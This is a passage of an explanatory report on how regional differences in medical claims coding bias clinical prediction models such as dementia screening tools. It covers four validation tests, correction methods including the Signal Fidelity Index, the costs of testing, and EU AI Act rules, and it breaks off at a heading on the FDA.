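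Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, pretrained models of five sizes on claims and hospital payment data from 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. The two largest, with 32 million and 101 million parameters, were best at predicting high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, while the 11-million-parameter model was enough for predicting new prescriptions. But the team split patients between training and test sets at random, so the models had trained on records from the test patients' hospitals. The results show that size can help within a known coding system, but not whether it helps in an unknown one. Aratake and colleagues acknowledge the lack of outside testing, which the other 487 of the 519 hospitals in their parent database could have provided.

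The main results for EHR-FM also don't show what happens when a model is moved to a different data source. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, pretrained the model on more than 3 million patients from Taiwan's national insurance database and 2 million from several US states, then fine-tuned and tested it on other patients from the same sources. Increasing the model from 160 million to 2.4 billion parameters raised its average AUROC over 11 diseases from 0.901 to 0.922 in the US data, but left it at about 0.95 in the Taiwanese data.

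A smaller experiment by Sun and colleagues is more informative about moving models between countries. They pretrained the 160-million-parameter version on different data mixtures, then fine-tuned each resulting model on US patients and tested it on other US patients.

| Pretraining data | Average AUROC in US patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| Taiwan only | 0.898 |
| US only | 0.910 |
| Both | 0.912 |

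Taiwanese records gave about half the benefit of American ones, even though the Taiwanese set had 60 times as many different entries. It contained 6 billion, while the US set contained 100 million, which the model read 60 times. Possible reasons include differences in coding, disease, drugs and medical practice. Every version was fine-tuned on American patients, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained and fine-tuned only on Taiwanese patients would perform in the United States.

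The researchers also tested EHR-FM in a place that was new to it, Stanford's hospitals in California. They tested it on six new diagnoses, after giving it between 1 and 128 local patients with each disease and an equal number without. It outperformed a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients at nearly every number of examples, and the largest version did better still. Pretraining elsewhere can therefore be a good substitute for pretraining locally, at least when a developer has some local labels. But the study compares EHR-FM with other models at Stanford, not with its own accuracy in Taiwan or the other US data, so it doesn't show how much of any loss in accuracy the local examples removed.

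Before this test, the team had to translate Stanford's codes, more than 20% of which didn't match EHR-FM's vocabulary. They had translated the Taiwanese data, where one drug can have hundreds of billing codes, using official tables and a language model. Translation reconciles different codes for the same thing, but it can't correct for doctors applying the same code at different thresholds or for diagnoses they never record.

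Local examples can help a model adjust to such habits, but their labels come from the same local records, as they did at Stanford. Using these examples therefore carries the same risk as recalibrating a model to local codes.

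## How to test and correct a model for coding differences

A developer can test a claims-trained model for coding differences in four ways: by running it in regions absent from its training data, comparing its scores with a direct measure of disease, following people who move between regions, or altering its input records. Researchers already use each of these methods for other purposes. No single test finds every error, so a model that passes one can still badly fail another.

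Models that look for undiagnosed dementia are obvious candidates for testing. Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin developed some from Medicare claims and electronic health records, for people aged 65 or over with no recorded dementia diagnosis or dementia drug. Such models could help most where doctors miss many cases, but claims from those places are a poor guide to whether the models work.

### Holding out whole regions

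If a developer splits patients between training and test sets at random, the test patients have the same doctors and coders as the training patients. *Leave-region-out validation* avoids this:

1. Divide the 306 hospital referral regions at random into five groups.
2. Train the model on four groups and score the patients in the remaining one. Repeat until every group has been the test set once.
3. Sort the regions into fifths by a published measure of coding intensity.
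4. In each fifth, compare the predicted rate of new codes with the actual rate. Also count the missed cases, meaning people who later received the code but whose scores were too low to prompt any action.

The measure used for sorting should come from outside the test data, because a region's own coded rate partly reflects how much disease it has. The most direct choice is the spreadsheet published by Finkelstein and colleagues, which has an adjustment factor for every region. Dartmouth's hospital care intensity index is a rougher guide because it measures care rather than coding. *Healthcare spending in the State of Louisiana* explains that the index compares patients' hospital days and doctors' visits in their last two years of life with the national average. For a dementia model, the regional dementia ratios from Bynum's team would be better than either.

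Two figures summarise calibration in each fifth. The first is the average predicted risk divided by the observed rate. In the earlier dementia example, the model predicted 30 new diagnoses per 1,000 people where the actual rates were 22 and 41, so the ratios are 1.36 and 0.73. The second is the *calibration slope*. According to *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, a slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, and one above 1 means they vary too little.

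The developer also needs both figures for the regions the model trained on. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality* trained a model on each of two surgical databases and tested each on both. On the other database, the models ranked patients well (AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.91), but their calibration slopes were only 0.28 and 0.49. The slopes were also low on the models' own databases (0.35 and 0.40), so the low slopes on the other database are not evidence that the move harmed calibration.

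Leave-region-out validation shows whether a model's predictions of codes depend on where it trained. If calibration worsens steadily from the lightest-coding fifth of regions to the heaviest, coding differences are a likely cause, but differences in illness could also contribute, since sicker regions tend to code more heavily. The test can't detect errors that cancel out, so the model in the two-region example would pass in Region B even though its prediction of 16% is about half the patient's true risk. The count of missed cases has the same weakness, because it leaves out patients whom doctors also missed.

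### Comparing scores with an anchor outcome

The second test repeats the first with an *anchor outcome*, a measure of disease that depends little on local coding, such as a laboratory value, a standardised examination or death. For each fifth of regions, the developer checks how many people with a given score are actually ill and how many ill people score below the threshold for action. These checks would reveal the error in the 16% prediction.

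Most people with low scores are healthy, so a simple random sample wastes much of the effort. *Identifying Medicare beneficiaries with dementia* shows a more efficient design. From 40,690 patients of a Massachusetts health system, the researchers drew 1,002, stratified by how likely dementia seemed from administrative data. Two neurologists and two psychiatrists then determined from the patients' records who had dementia. The analysis of such a sample has to weight each person by the number of people they represent. If the team examines one in 50 low-scoring people, each missed case it finds counts as 50, so the estimate of missed cases can depend heavily on a few patients.

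Specialists who review records can find only what local doctors examined and wrote down, so their verdicts may also differ between regions. It is safer to test people directly, as in the national survey that Gianattasio and colleagues linked to claims. A developer could run a model on the same linked claims. Nursing homes are another source, because their staff assess residents' thinking in a standard way. In *A comparison of measures for identifying possible dementia* (2025), which studied residents of nursing homes for US veterans, diagnosis codes identified 56.5% of those whom this assessment classed as cognitively impaired and were absent for 80.0% of the others. But not all cognitive impairment is dementia, and few of the people a screening programme would invite live in nursing homes.

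Ordinary laboratory results exist only for people whose doctors ordered the test, which limits their use for checking a model's scores. Deaths are recorded whether or not a doctor ordered a test. If a score means the same thing everywhere, people with the same score should die at similar rates in every fifth, other things being equal. Poverty and the quality of treatment also affect death rates, so this check works better for heart failure than for a disease that rarely kills.

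A model that fails against a good anchor gives wrong estimates of disease. The test doesn't show whether the errors come from the patients' records or from the labels the model trained on, and the choice of remedy depends on which it is.

### Scoring people before and after a move

The third test applies the mover design to the model's scores. The developer scores each person on claims from the year before a move, then again on claims from a full year after it. The two periods mustn't overlap, or the second score will still reflect codes from the old region.

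Scores rise with age, and moving may also affect them, so the comparison needs a control group of people who moved between regions of similar coding intensity. Suppose that 10% of people in both groups score above the threshold before they move. Afterwards, 12% of those who moved between light-coding regions score above it, compared with 17% of those who moved to a heavy-coding region. Moving to a heavy-coding region then accounts for about five percentage points of the second group's increase. If the model measured health alone, the two groups' results should have changed by about the same amount.

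Models that look for undiagnosed disease normally stop scoring people once a doctor has made the diagnosis, and doctors in heavy-coding regions make more diagnoses. Dropping those people from the test would remove many of the highest scores and hide part of the effect. The developer should keep them in and leave the target diagnosis out of the inputs.

Comparing a model's scores for the same person before and after a move needs no labels and holds most of the person's health constant. It can't show which score is closer to the truth, or whether the labels in the training data were accurate. It also works poorly for dementia, because people often move when their memory fails, so a higher score after the move may reflect real decline.

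### Removing codes from the records

The fourth test estimates how the model's decisions would change if the same patients had lived somewhere with different coding. The developer copies the test records, adds or removes codes in the copy at the rates researchers have measured between regions, runs the model on both versions and counts the decisions that change. Because the patients are the same in both versions, any difference in decisions must come from the records.

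Miami and St. Paul are the extremes among the published factors, at 0.87 and 1.10. For people of equal health, the adjusted scores should match:

St. Paul score × 1.10 = Miami score × 0.87

The St. Paul score should therefore be 0.87 ÷ 1.10 = 0.79 times the Miami score. A group averaging 1.20 in Miami would average about 0.95 in St. Paul.

Part of a risk score comes from age and sex, which coding doesn't affect. If these make up 0.40 of the Miami score of 1.20, diagnoses contribute the other 0.80 and have to account for the whole fall of 0.25. The diagnosis part therefore has to fall by about 31%, so deleting 21% of the Miami codes would be a mistake.

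Even the 31% doesn't determine which codes to remove. Suppose 1,000 people in Miami each have three recorded conditions with equal weight in the risk score. A diagnostic model adds 0.08 for each condition and the clinic invites everyone with a score of 0.20 or more for a scan, so all 1,000 get an invitation. Here are three ways to remove 31% of the conditions:

| Deletion pattern | People still invited |
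|---|---|
| Remove the mildest condition from 93% of people and nothing else | about 70 |
| Remove each condition independently with a 31% chance | about 330 |
| Remove all three conditions from 31% of people | about 690 |

All three patterns produce the same average risk score. The first could arise if St. Paul's doctors ignored mild disease, and the third if some of its residents rarely saw a doctor. The example exaggerates the differences by placing everyone just above the threshold, but testing with only one deletion pattern could still give a misleading answer.

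A developer should therefore try several deletion patterns and report the range of results. If few decisions change under any pattern, the model is robust to missing codes of this kind. If the results vary widely, the developer needs deletion rates for individual conditions. Researchers could estimate these by repeating the mover regression for each condition.

The developer should delete whole conditions rather than individual claim lines, because heart failure that appears on six claims would almost never disappear from a record if each line had a 31% chance of deletion. The developer also has to decide whether to remove related tests and prescriptions. The drugs should stay in the record if St. Paul's doctors know about the heart failure and just don't record it, but should be removed if the doctors never found it. Researchers disagree about how much each explanation contributes, so the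 test should include both.

Adding codes is harder than removing them, because the developer has to choose which patients get the new codes. To test a move from St. Paul to Miami, the developer can more simply use real Miami records as the fuller version and thinned copies of them as the St. Paul version. Thinning can't imitate upcoding, so to imitate it the developer would have to add false codes to healthy people's records.

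The fourth test is the easiest to run, since it needs no new patients or outcomes. But it changes only the model's inputs, so it can't detect faulty labels. The published factors are also old, and they average over many hospitals and diseases.

### How many patients the tests need

The standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. The margin of error, taken as two standard deviations, is therefore about 20% of the observed rate with 100 new diagnoses and about 6% with 1,000. The average region in the national dementia study had about 470 new diagnoses in a year, for a margin of 9%. A region with a tenth as many would have a margin of 29%, about as large as the shortfall in the regions that diagnose dementia least. *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data* presents its calibration results separately for datasets with at least 500 and at least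 1,000 patients with the outcome, and either number would be a sensible minimum for judging a single region.

Grouping regions into fifths largely solves this problem. Each fifth would have more than 28,000 new dementia diagnoses, and the margin of error from chance alone would be about 1%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 61 or so regions in a fifth also differ in ways unrelated to coding. A developer can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole regions instead of individual patients.

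Anchor outcomes are much scarcer. To estimate within ten percentage points the share of dementia cases a model misses, a developer needs about 100 people with dementia. If 12% of older people have it, the developer must examine about 800 people. Doing this for each fifth would take 4,000 people, and doing it for each of 306 regions would take about 245,000. The 7,901 survey respondents in Gianattasio's study would be enough to compare fifths, at least roughly, but far too few to check each region.

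The mover test has to group regions too, because few people move between any given pair. Finkelstein and colleagues had nearly half a million movers over 11 years, but only about five for each possible pair of origin and destination.

In the deletion test, estimated deletion rates are less precise when few people have a code. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the precision of these estimates. Suppose 12% of a million people in one region have a heart-failure code, compared with 9% of 10,000 people in another. If the two populations are equally ill, the estimated deletion rate is 1 − 9/12 = 25%, and the formula gives a guaranteed margin of about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a code one tenth as common, the guaranteed margin exceeds 100 points and is useless. These margins are deliberately conservative, and ordinary margins of error would be about 5 points for the common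 code and 15 for the rare one.

Statistical methods cannot make up for having too few patients in a small rural county. Analysts often pull estimates for small areas towards the average of similar places, which makes the estimates more accurate overall. But this also makes unusual counties, which a coding test is meant to find, look ordinary. It is better to list counties with too few patients as untested than to count them as having passed.

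### Recalibration and regional inputs

Every correction relies on an assumption about what the claims leave out. Local recalibration, the simplest correction, assumes that the local outcome data are closer to the truth than the model is. Anchor outcomes usually meet this assumption, but local codes may not, as the two-region example showed. Recalibration needs relatively few anchor outcomes because it estimates only one or two numbers, but it can't correct the order in which the model ranks patients. The surgical study recommends recalibrating its models at each site, which is reasonable there because the outcome is death in hospital.

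Another option is to give the model the patient's region, or the region's rate of doctors' visits, as an input. On its own, this only makes the model better at predicting local codes, so it would give the woman in Region B 15% rather than 30%.

To correct for this, the developer can train the model with the regional input and then set that input to the same reference value for everyone when scoring. This assumes that people with the same records are equally ill in every region, so that any difference in their chance of receiving a code comes from coding. The method may correct for missing labels, but not for missing inputs. If the developer sets the woman's region to Region A, her record still lists only two of her three conditions, so the model gives her 0.16 instead of 0.24.

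A model that uses a visit rate as an input can apply what it learns to regions it has never seen. This assumes that visits reflect how closely doctors observe patients rather than how ill the patients are, which is also the disputed assumption in Wennberg's visit correction. The regional average is a safer input than a person's own number of visits, since people who feel ill see doctors more often.

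Zhou and colleagues correct the inputs instead. They delete codes from the training data until each is as common as in the new region, then retrain the model. They prove that this reproduces the new region's data if the two populations have the same diseases and outcomes, codes go missing at random, and the new region records every code less often than the old one. The method doesn't require knowing how many codes either region misses.

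The method worked on data that the researchers had altered to meet these conditions. In one set of bank records, it lowered a linear model's error from 0.371 to 0.338, the same error as a model trained directly on data from the new setting. On this scale, guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 1.

It failed on real data. The team predicted deaths within 48 hours in intensive care at two hospitals with about 3,000 patients each, and measured the AUROC:

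| Model | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other hospital, no correction | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Trained at the other hospital, after deleting entries | 0.555 | 0.511 |

The correction made the ranking worse in both directions. Each hospital recorded some things more often than the other, the patients probably differed, and doctors don't order tests at random. Regional claims would violate the correction's assumptions in much the same ways, so thinned records are better suited to testing a model than to retraining it.

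### Labels from outside the claims

A developer can also replace the codes used as labels with an anchor outcome. For example, the dementia model eRADAR was trained on health records linked to a long-running research study of older people, which supplied the labels. This approach assumes that the anchor is equally accurate everywhere and that the people in whom it was measured resemble the patients the model will score, which may not be true of volunteers for memory research. Replacing the labels also doesn't make the inputs more complete.

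*Positive-unlabelled learning* needs less outside data. It treats patients with a code as ill and everyone else as an unknown mixture of ill and healthy people, whereas an ordinary model treats everyone without a code as healthy. In its simplest form, it assumes that the coded patients are a random sample of all patients with the disease. If doctors code half of all cases, regardless of who the patients are, then everyone's chance of disease is twice their chance of a code. In Region B, doubling the 15% chance of a code would give the correct 30% chance of disease.

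To use the method, we still need to know that doctors code half the cases. That figure has to come from an anchor sample or an outside estimate of prevalence, and it may differ by region. The method also assumes that coded cases are a random sample of all cases, which is doubtful. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* points out that patients with severe symptoms are more likely to get a diagnosis, and that stigma keeps some conditions out of the record. Gianattasio and colleagues found that people whose dementia was missing from claims were younger and healthier than those with a code. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* estimates the number of uncoded cases without assuming a random sample, but it must rely on some other assumption, because claims alone are compatible with almost any prevalence. Upcoding is a problem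 for all these methods because they treat everyone with a code as ill.

Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, tried a more elaborate version on real records from the UCLA health system. Of 97,403 patients, 4,250 had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The team first trained a model to predict who had a diagnosis, and treated the people with the lowest scores as healthy. Within each racial and ethnic group, they labelled the highest-scoring undiagnosed people as ill until the group's total matched an outside estimate of prevalence. They then trained a second model on the new labels.

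This model identified 77% to 81% of the people with Alzheimer's in each group, compared with 39% to 53% for ordinary models. But the team didn't examine any patients, and counted undiagnosed people as having Alzheimer's if their records showed other diagnoses or drugs that suggest it. Four of the model's 20 most important inputs overlapped with those diagnoses, and the most important of all was a general dementia code. So to some extent, the model found people whose doctors already knew or suspected that they had dementia.

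The totals also give reason for caution:

| Group | Diagnosed with Alzheimer's | Outside estimate of prevalence | Final model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 18.7% |
| Black | 5.8% | 18.6% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14% | 18.5% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 19.3% |

The final model's estimates are well above the outside estimates because the team set the cut-offs to match the number of people with diagnoses or drugs that suggest Alzheimer's. UCLA's patients may be sicker than the general population, but it is more likely that many people with these diagnoses or drugs don't have Alzheimer's.

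Tran and colleagues also checked the results against genetic risk, which doctors' coding habits can't affect. Among white and Hispanic patients, undiagnosed people the model flagged had a higher average genetic risk than those it didn't. Among Black patients, the flagged group's average was slightly lower, perhaps because the risk score came from studies of people of European descent. The check suggests that the model found some real cases, but can't show how many. All the patients came from one health system, so the study doesn't test the method across regions.

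### The Signal Fidelity Index

The Signal Fidelity Index (SFI) adjusts a model's prediction for each patient according to how reliable that patient's diagnosis codes appear to be. Spoto and colleagues suggested such an index without defining it. *Signal Fidelity Index-Aware Calibration for Dementia Predictions Across Heterogeneous Real-World Data* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) later defined one for dementia. This index averages six component scores, each from 0 to 1, for each patient's record.

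| Component | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Share of the patient's dementia codes that name a particular disease |
| Temporal consistency | 1 minus the rate at which the diagnosis code changes from one encounter to the next |
| Entropy | 1 minus the normalised Shannon entropy of the codes, a measure of how evenly they are spread over different diagnoses |
| Contextual concordance | Share of encounters with a code from a suitable setting, such as a neurology clinic |
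| Medication alignment | Share of dementia-coded encounters that also have a dementia drug |
| Trajectory stability | 1 if the most common hospital code is also the most common outpatient code, otherwise 0 |

The correction multiplies the model's raw score by a factor that depends on the index:

corrected score = raw score × [1 + α × (patient's SFI − reference SFI) ÷ reference SFI]

The reference SFI is the average in the training data, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the reference is 0.60, α is 2 and the raw score is 0.20. A patient with an SFI of 0.75 gets a corrected score of 0.30, and one with an SFI of 0.45 gets 0.10. At an SFI of 0.30 the score falls to zero, and below that it becomes negative. Because corrected scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, the developer has to limit them to that range.

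MGH CLAI, the research group behind the index, reports testing a later version on 3,550 synthetic datasets covering six conditions. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of ill people a model flags with the share of flagged people who are ill.

| Condition | Best α | Rise in F1 | Rise in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 2.5 | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| ADHD in adults | 2.5 | 31.6% | 4.7% |
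| Bipolar disorder in older people | 2.5 | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 2.25 | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| High blood pressure | 1.0 | 8.0% | 40.1% |
| Fibromyalgia | 0.5 | 4.2% | 5.2% |

These gains are large, but the 2025 simulation suggests they may have little to do with coding differences. Its model predicted dementia from age and race alone. The simulation generated each patient's codes and drugs from their true dementia status, giving a dementia drug to 90% of people with dementia and 3% of the others. The SFI uses those codes and drugs, so multiplying by it adds strong evidence about who has dementia.

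The AUROC supports this explanation. The model scored 0.715 on data like those it had trained on, 0.687 on the other datasets and 0.799 after the correction. Correcting for a change of dataset shouldn't raise the score far above 0.715. Coding differences also couldn't have caused the drop to 0.687, because the model didn't use any codes. A fairer comparison would be with a model that also had the codes and drugs as inputs.

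MGH CLAI reports that the SFI did better than five standard recalibration methods. One of them, isotonic regression, reduced the AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.56. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two patients, so it must have given nearly everyone the same score. The SFI's advantage is expected, because it adds information while the five methods only rescale the model's scores.

The correction may also work in the wrong direction for a programme that looks for missed disease. A woman in a rural county with a few codes for memory loss, no specialist visits and no dementia drug would have a low SFI, so the formula would reduce her score, perhaps to zero, although she is the kind of patient the programme should find. For someone with no dementia-related codes, specificity and medication alignment require dividing by zero. The index makes more sense for checking whether people with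 a dementia code really have dementia, since a poor record is then a reason for doubt.

Even there, some components are questionable. In Gianattasio's data, people with only unspecified dementia codes were at least as likely to have dementia as people with only specific ones. A doctor who first records memory loss and later diagnoses Alzheimer's has done the job well, but changing the code lowers the patient's temporal consistency.

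Neither Cheng and colleagues nor MGH CLAI reports a trial on real patients, and MGH CLAI calls validation at several sites the critical next step. The developer needs labels once for each disease to choose α, but doesn't need them in each new region. According to the derivation by Cheng and colleagues, the formula can help only if patients with better records are ill more often than the model predicts. The developer could test this directly with an anchor sample. Among people with the same raw score, those with a low SFI should have less dementia on examination. If they have as much or more, the correction would make the model worse.

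## Whether models in use should have to pass such a test

A developer who tests a model for coding differences learns something useful, but it doesn't follow that regulators, hospitals or insurers should insist on the test. Every compulsory test costs money and delays models that might help patients. The case for insisting has five premises:

1. Coding intensity differs enough between places to change a model's inputs and labels.
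2. Developers can learn about the differences before a model goes into use, and the differences last long enough to test against.
3. The differences change decisions about patients.
4. Ordinary external validation, which checks a model on records from somewhere new, doesn't reveal them.
5. The test costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

If all five claims are true, a developer who skips the test exposes patients to a foreseeable, easily avoidable error. But if coding differences rarely change a decision, or if ordinary checks already catch them, a compulsory test would mostly add paperwork.

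### How much of the variation is real illness

One objection to the first premise is that much of the regional variation in recorded illness is real. When people move to another region, their recorded illness changes by only about half of the gap between the two regions, and heavy-coding regions tend to have sicker patients. A regulator who treated every regional difference in scores as a coding error would penalise models for detecting real disease.

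The argument depends only on the other half of the gap. The mover studies are good evidence for that half, and private insurers differ from one another by similar amounts. The premise is therefore well supported for a model's inputs.

The evidence is weaker for labels. New dementia diagnoses vary between regions far more than the measured risk factors predict, but the regional estimates of how many cases are missing from claims data come from small samples. For most other diseases, nobody has measured how the accuracy of the codes varies by region. It probably does vary, but a developer would have to assume this.

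If a model fails the test because it predicts too few diagnoses in Miami, the cause may be real illness that its inputs don't capture. Someone would have to examine a sample of patients before blaming the model or the local doctors.

### Old figures and changing codes

The published regional factors come from claims that end in 2008, and coding has changed since then, so a model could pass a test based on those factors and still fail in clinics in 2027.

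Most of the tests don't need exact figures, though. Sorting regions into fifths requires only a rough ranking by coding intensity. In the deletion test, a developer can try removing different shares of the recorded conditions, for example from 10% to 40%. If the model's decisions barely change across that range, the outdated published factors hardly matter. If the decisions change a lot, a current estimate is worth paying for.

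CMS could supply one, since it holds the claims of everyone in fee-for-service Medicare and could repeat the mover regression every few years. MedPAC already re-estimates the gap between private plans and traditional Medicare every year. Having CMS do this would be much cheaper than having each developer do it.

There is good evidence that regions code differently and will probably continue to do so for years, but nobody can currently say how much two given regions differ. A single test before launch is less informative when coding practices change faster, so a sensible rule would require developers to repeat the test.

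### Whether patients come to harm

The evidence is the weakest part of the argument for requiring such a test. No study seems to have compared how many cases a diagnostic model misses in heavy-coding and light-coding regions, and models moved within one country usually lost little ranking accuracy.

Missing codes will still almost certainly affect some decisions, because they can move a sick person's score below a clinic's threshold. How often this happens depends on how many people score near the threshold and, as the deletion example showed, on which codes are missing.

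A changed decision isn't always harmful. If doctors in light-coding regions leave only mild disease uncoded, a person who isn't invited for a scan may lose little, and may avoid a scan that would have found nothing. The harm is greater where treatment works and delay worsens the outcome.

A defender of the test may argue that researchers haven't found harm because they haven't looked for it, and that the usual measures, such as AUROC against local codes, would fail to detect it. This reasonably explains the lack of evidence but doesn't show that harm occurs. The nearest documented case is an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted how much care they would use. That error came from unequal spending by race, however, and the size of any similar effect from regional coding is conjecture.

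### Local monitoring

A hospital that continually monitors its model in use may seem to need no special test. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, describes ongoing, systematic monitoring as increasingly relevant to keeping AI devices safe and effective. The FDA notes that many of these devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

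Monitoring would catch some coding problems. If a clinic installed note-writing software and the average patient's record suddenly grew by a third, anyone tracking the model's inputs would notice. A hospital would also notice if the model predicted far more diagnoses than its doctors made.

But much of this monitoring is designed to detect *drift*, meaning change over time, so it can miss a model that has underestimated risk in a light-coding region since its first day of use. Comparing the model's predictions with local diagnoses may not reveal the error either, because missing inputs and missing labels can cancel out. This happened in the two-region example, where a monitoring team would have found no problem.

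Validation against codes therefore misses the problem, but other kinds of validation may not. A hospital that checks scores against laboratory results, a cancer registry or examinations of its own patients already does most of what the anchor test requires. The argument supports changing external validation so that developers include regions with different coding habits and at least one measure of disease that doesn't come from the local codes.

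### What the tests would cost

Anchor outcomes are scarce, and a small company may have records from only one health system. If regulators required examinations of thousands of people across the country, only the few firms that can afford them might remain in the market, whether or not their models are better.

The four tests require very different amounts of work and data. Anyone with a working model and patient records can delete codes and rerun the model in about an afternoon. Holding out regions or following patients who move requires national claims data, which large insurers have but small developers would have to buy or borrow. Only the anchor test requires someone to examine patients, and developers could share one sample of older people with both Medicare claims and cognitive tests to check every dementia model. A public body could hold the sample, run each developer's model on it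 and return only the results, without giving developers the patient records.

Whether an anchor study is worth its cost depends heavily on how many people the model will screen. Here is an invented case, in which examining 4,000 people at $500 each costs $2 million:

| | Large insurer | Small health system |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Of these, in light-coding areas | 200,000 | 4,000 |
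| Sick people the model misses there because of coding (1%) | 2,000 | 40 |
| Loss if each missed case costs the patient $1,000 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |

The large insurer breaks even in the first year if the study leads to a correction that works. The small system would spend fifty times what it could save. The 1% and the $1,000 are guesses, so even the large insurer's result could be much better or much worse. The deletion test is cheap enough to justify without such figures. For the anchor test, the premise about cost holds only for widely used models or for samples that many developers share.

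It may also make sense to put some of the duty of testing on the buyer. An insurer that runs a model on its members has their claims, knows where they live and can often obtain laboratory results, while the company that sold the model may have none of this information.

### Testing without a pass mark

We can be confident that coding differences change the inputs and that validation against local codes can miss the resulting errors. How much harm those errors cause is conjecture, as is the claim that the more expensive tests would be worth their cost.

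This is enough to justify requiring developers of widely used models to run the cheap tests and publish the results, but not to justify a pass mark. Suppose a regulator required the ratio of predicted to observed diagnoses to stay between 0.8 and 1.25 in each fifth of regions. The dementia model with ratios of 1.36 and 0.73 would fail, but it might still be the best tool available where doctors miss the most cases, and withdrawing it could leave those patients worse off. A fixed limit would also reward developers for matching local codes, which can move a model further from the truth.

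Published results would begin to fill the gap in the evidence. If fifty developers ran the deletion test and almost no decisions changed, regulators could drop the requirement. If many decisions changed, they would have a reason to pay for anchor samples and some basis for setting a limit.

### Which uses need the test most

The case is strongest for models that look for undiagnosed disease. The people such a model is meant to find have no code for the disease, so no one can tell from local claims whom it missed. Coding habits also tend to work against the programme's purpose, because the model may have the least information in the places where doctors overlook the most disease. Anyone relying on such a model to decide whom to examine should want an anchor test, at least for a serious and treatable disease.

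Models that predict cost are easier to check, because an insurer that forecasts next year's spending will know the actual figure within a year or so. If local coding habits affect spending, the model should reflect them. Retraining on recent local data is then the right remedy for inaccurate forecasts, and testing the model against patients' actual disease would add little.

Models used to set payments are a harder case because the insurer that benefits from a higher prediction can also influence the codes. Medicare tries to address this with a fixed deduction for private plans. Overpayment matters, but the immediate loss from an error falls on taxpayers and competing insurers, so it calls for auditing plans more than for testing a model's effect on diagnosis. Laboratory results from a sample of members would help an auditor distinguish sicker patients from more complete coding.

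If someone reuses a cost model to decide who gets extra care, the model needs the same test as a disease-finding model. Whether a rule applies should therefore depend on the decision people make with a score, whatever the developer trained the model to predict.

Researchers also use claims to select patients, and the effect of coding errors depends on what they do next. Suppose two areas each have 1,000 people with dementia. At the rates Gianattasio's team estimated for the highest and lowest US census divisions, 60% and 36%, a researcher who recruits people with a dementia code will find 600 of them in the first area and 360 in the second. If the study is a drug trial whose doctors examine everyone before enrolment, a false code wastes one appointment. But people with dementia who have no code lose the chance to take part, and since they tend to have milder cases, researchers may learn little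 from the trial about how the drug works in early disease.

If the researcher counts codes without examining anyone, the findings will contain the error. Dementia would appear 67% more common in the first area, even if none of the codes were false. A study that compares regions this way needs an anchor sample as much as a screening programme does. For trial recruitment, a quick check of where the candidates come from may be enough.

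### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing regional coding. The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the developer intends the system to be used. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases likely to affect health, and identify gaps in the data. The requirement on bias applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which would include a diagnostic model if low scores lead to fewer tests and so to fewer codes.

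These rules haven't started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The new dates depend on how the Act classifies a system:

| Use | Start of the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Setting health-insurance premiums | 2 December 2027 |
| Judging eligibility for public healthcare, by or for a public authority | 2 December 2027 |
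| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment under the EU's medical device law | 2 August 2028 |

The first two uses come from Annex III of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission gives examples that help classify claims-based models. It lists a system that predicts a group's yearly medical costs to set their premium under insurance pricing. A system that invites people to preventive screening and also judges whether they are eligible is high-risk. One that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside the eligibility category, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude anyone. A programme with 500 scans to offer and 2,000 people above the threshold would struggle to meet that condition. A model outside this category could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device.

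Models already on the market get further relief, because the rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that sells a diagnostic model to private clinics before August 2028 and doesn't significantly change its design afterward may never have to meet Article 10. This gives companies a reason to avoid major updates to a kind of model that needs regular updating.

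Medical devices may also leave the high-risk regime. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that they remain in it for now, but the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's device law the main framework for them. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, says very few provisions of the AI Act would then apply.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require testing across levels of coding intensity; it doesn't mention coding or prescribe any test. But a developer selling a claims-based diagnostic model in several countries could hardly show that its data suit each setting without considering how doctors there record disease, so a regulator could reasonably ask about it. However, the duty to consider the setting applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and most of the standards that might make it concrete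 don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

### The FDA and claims-based tools

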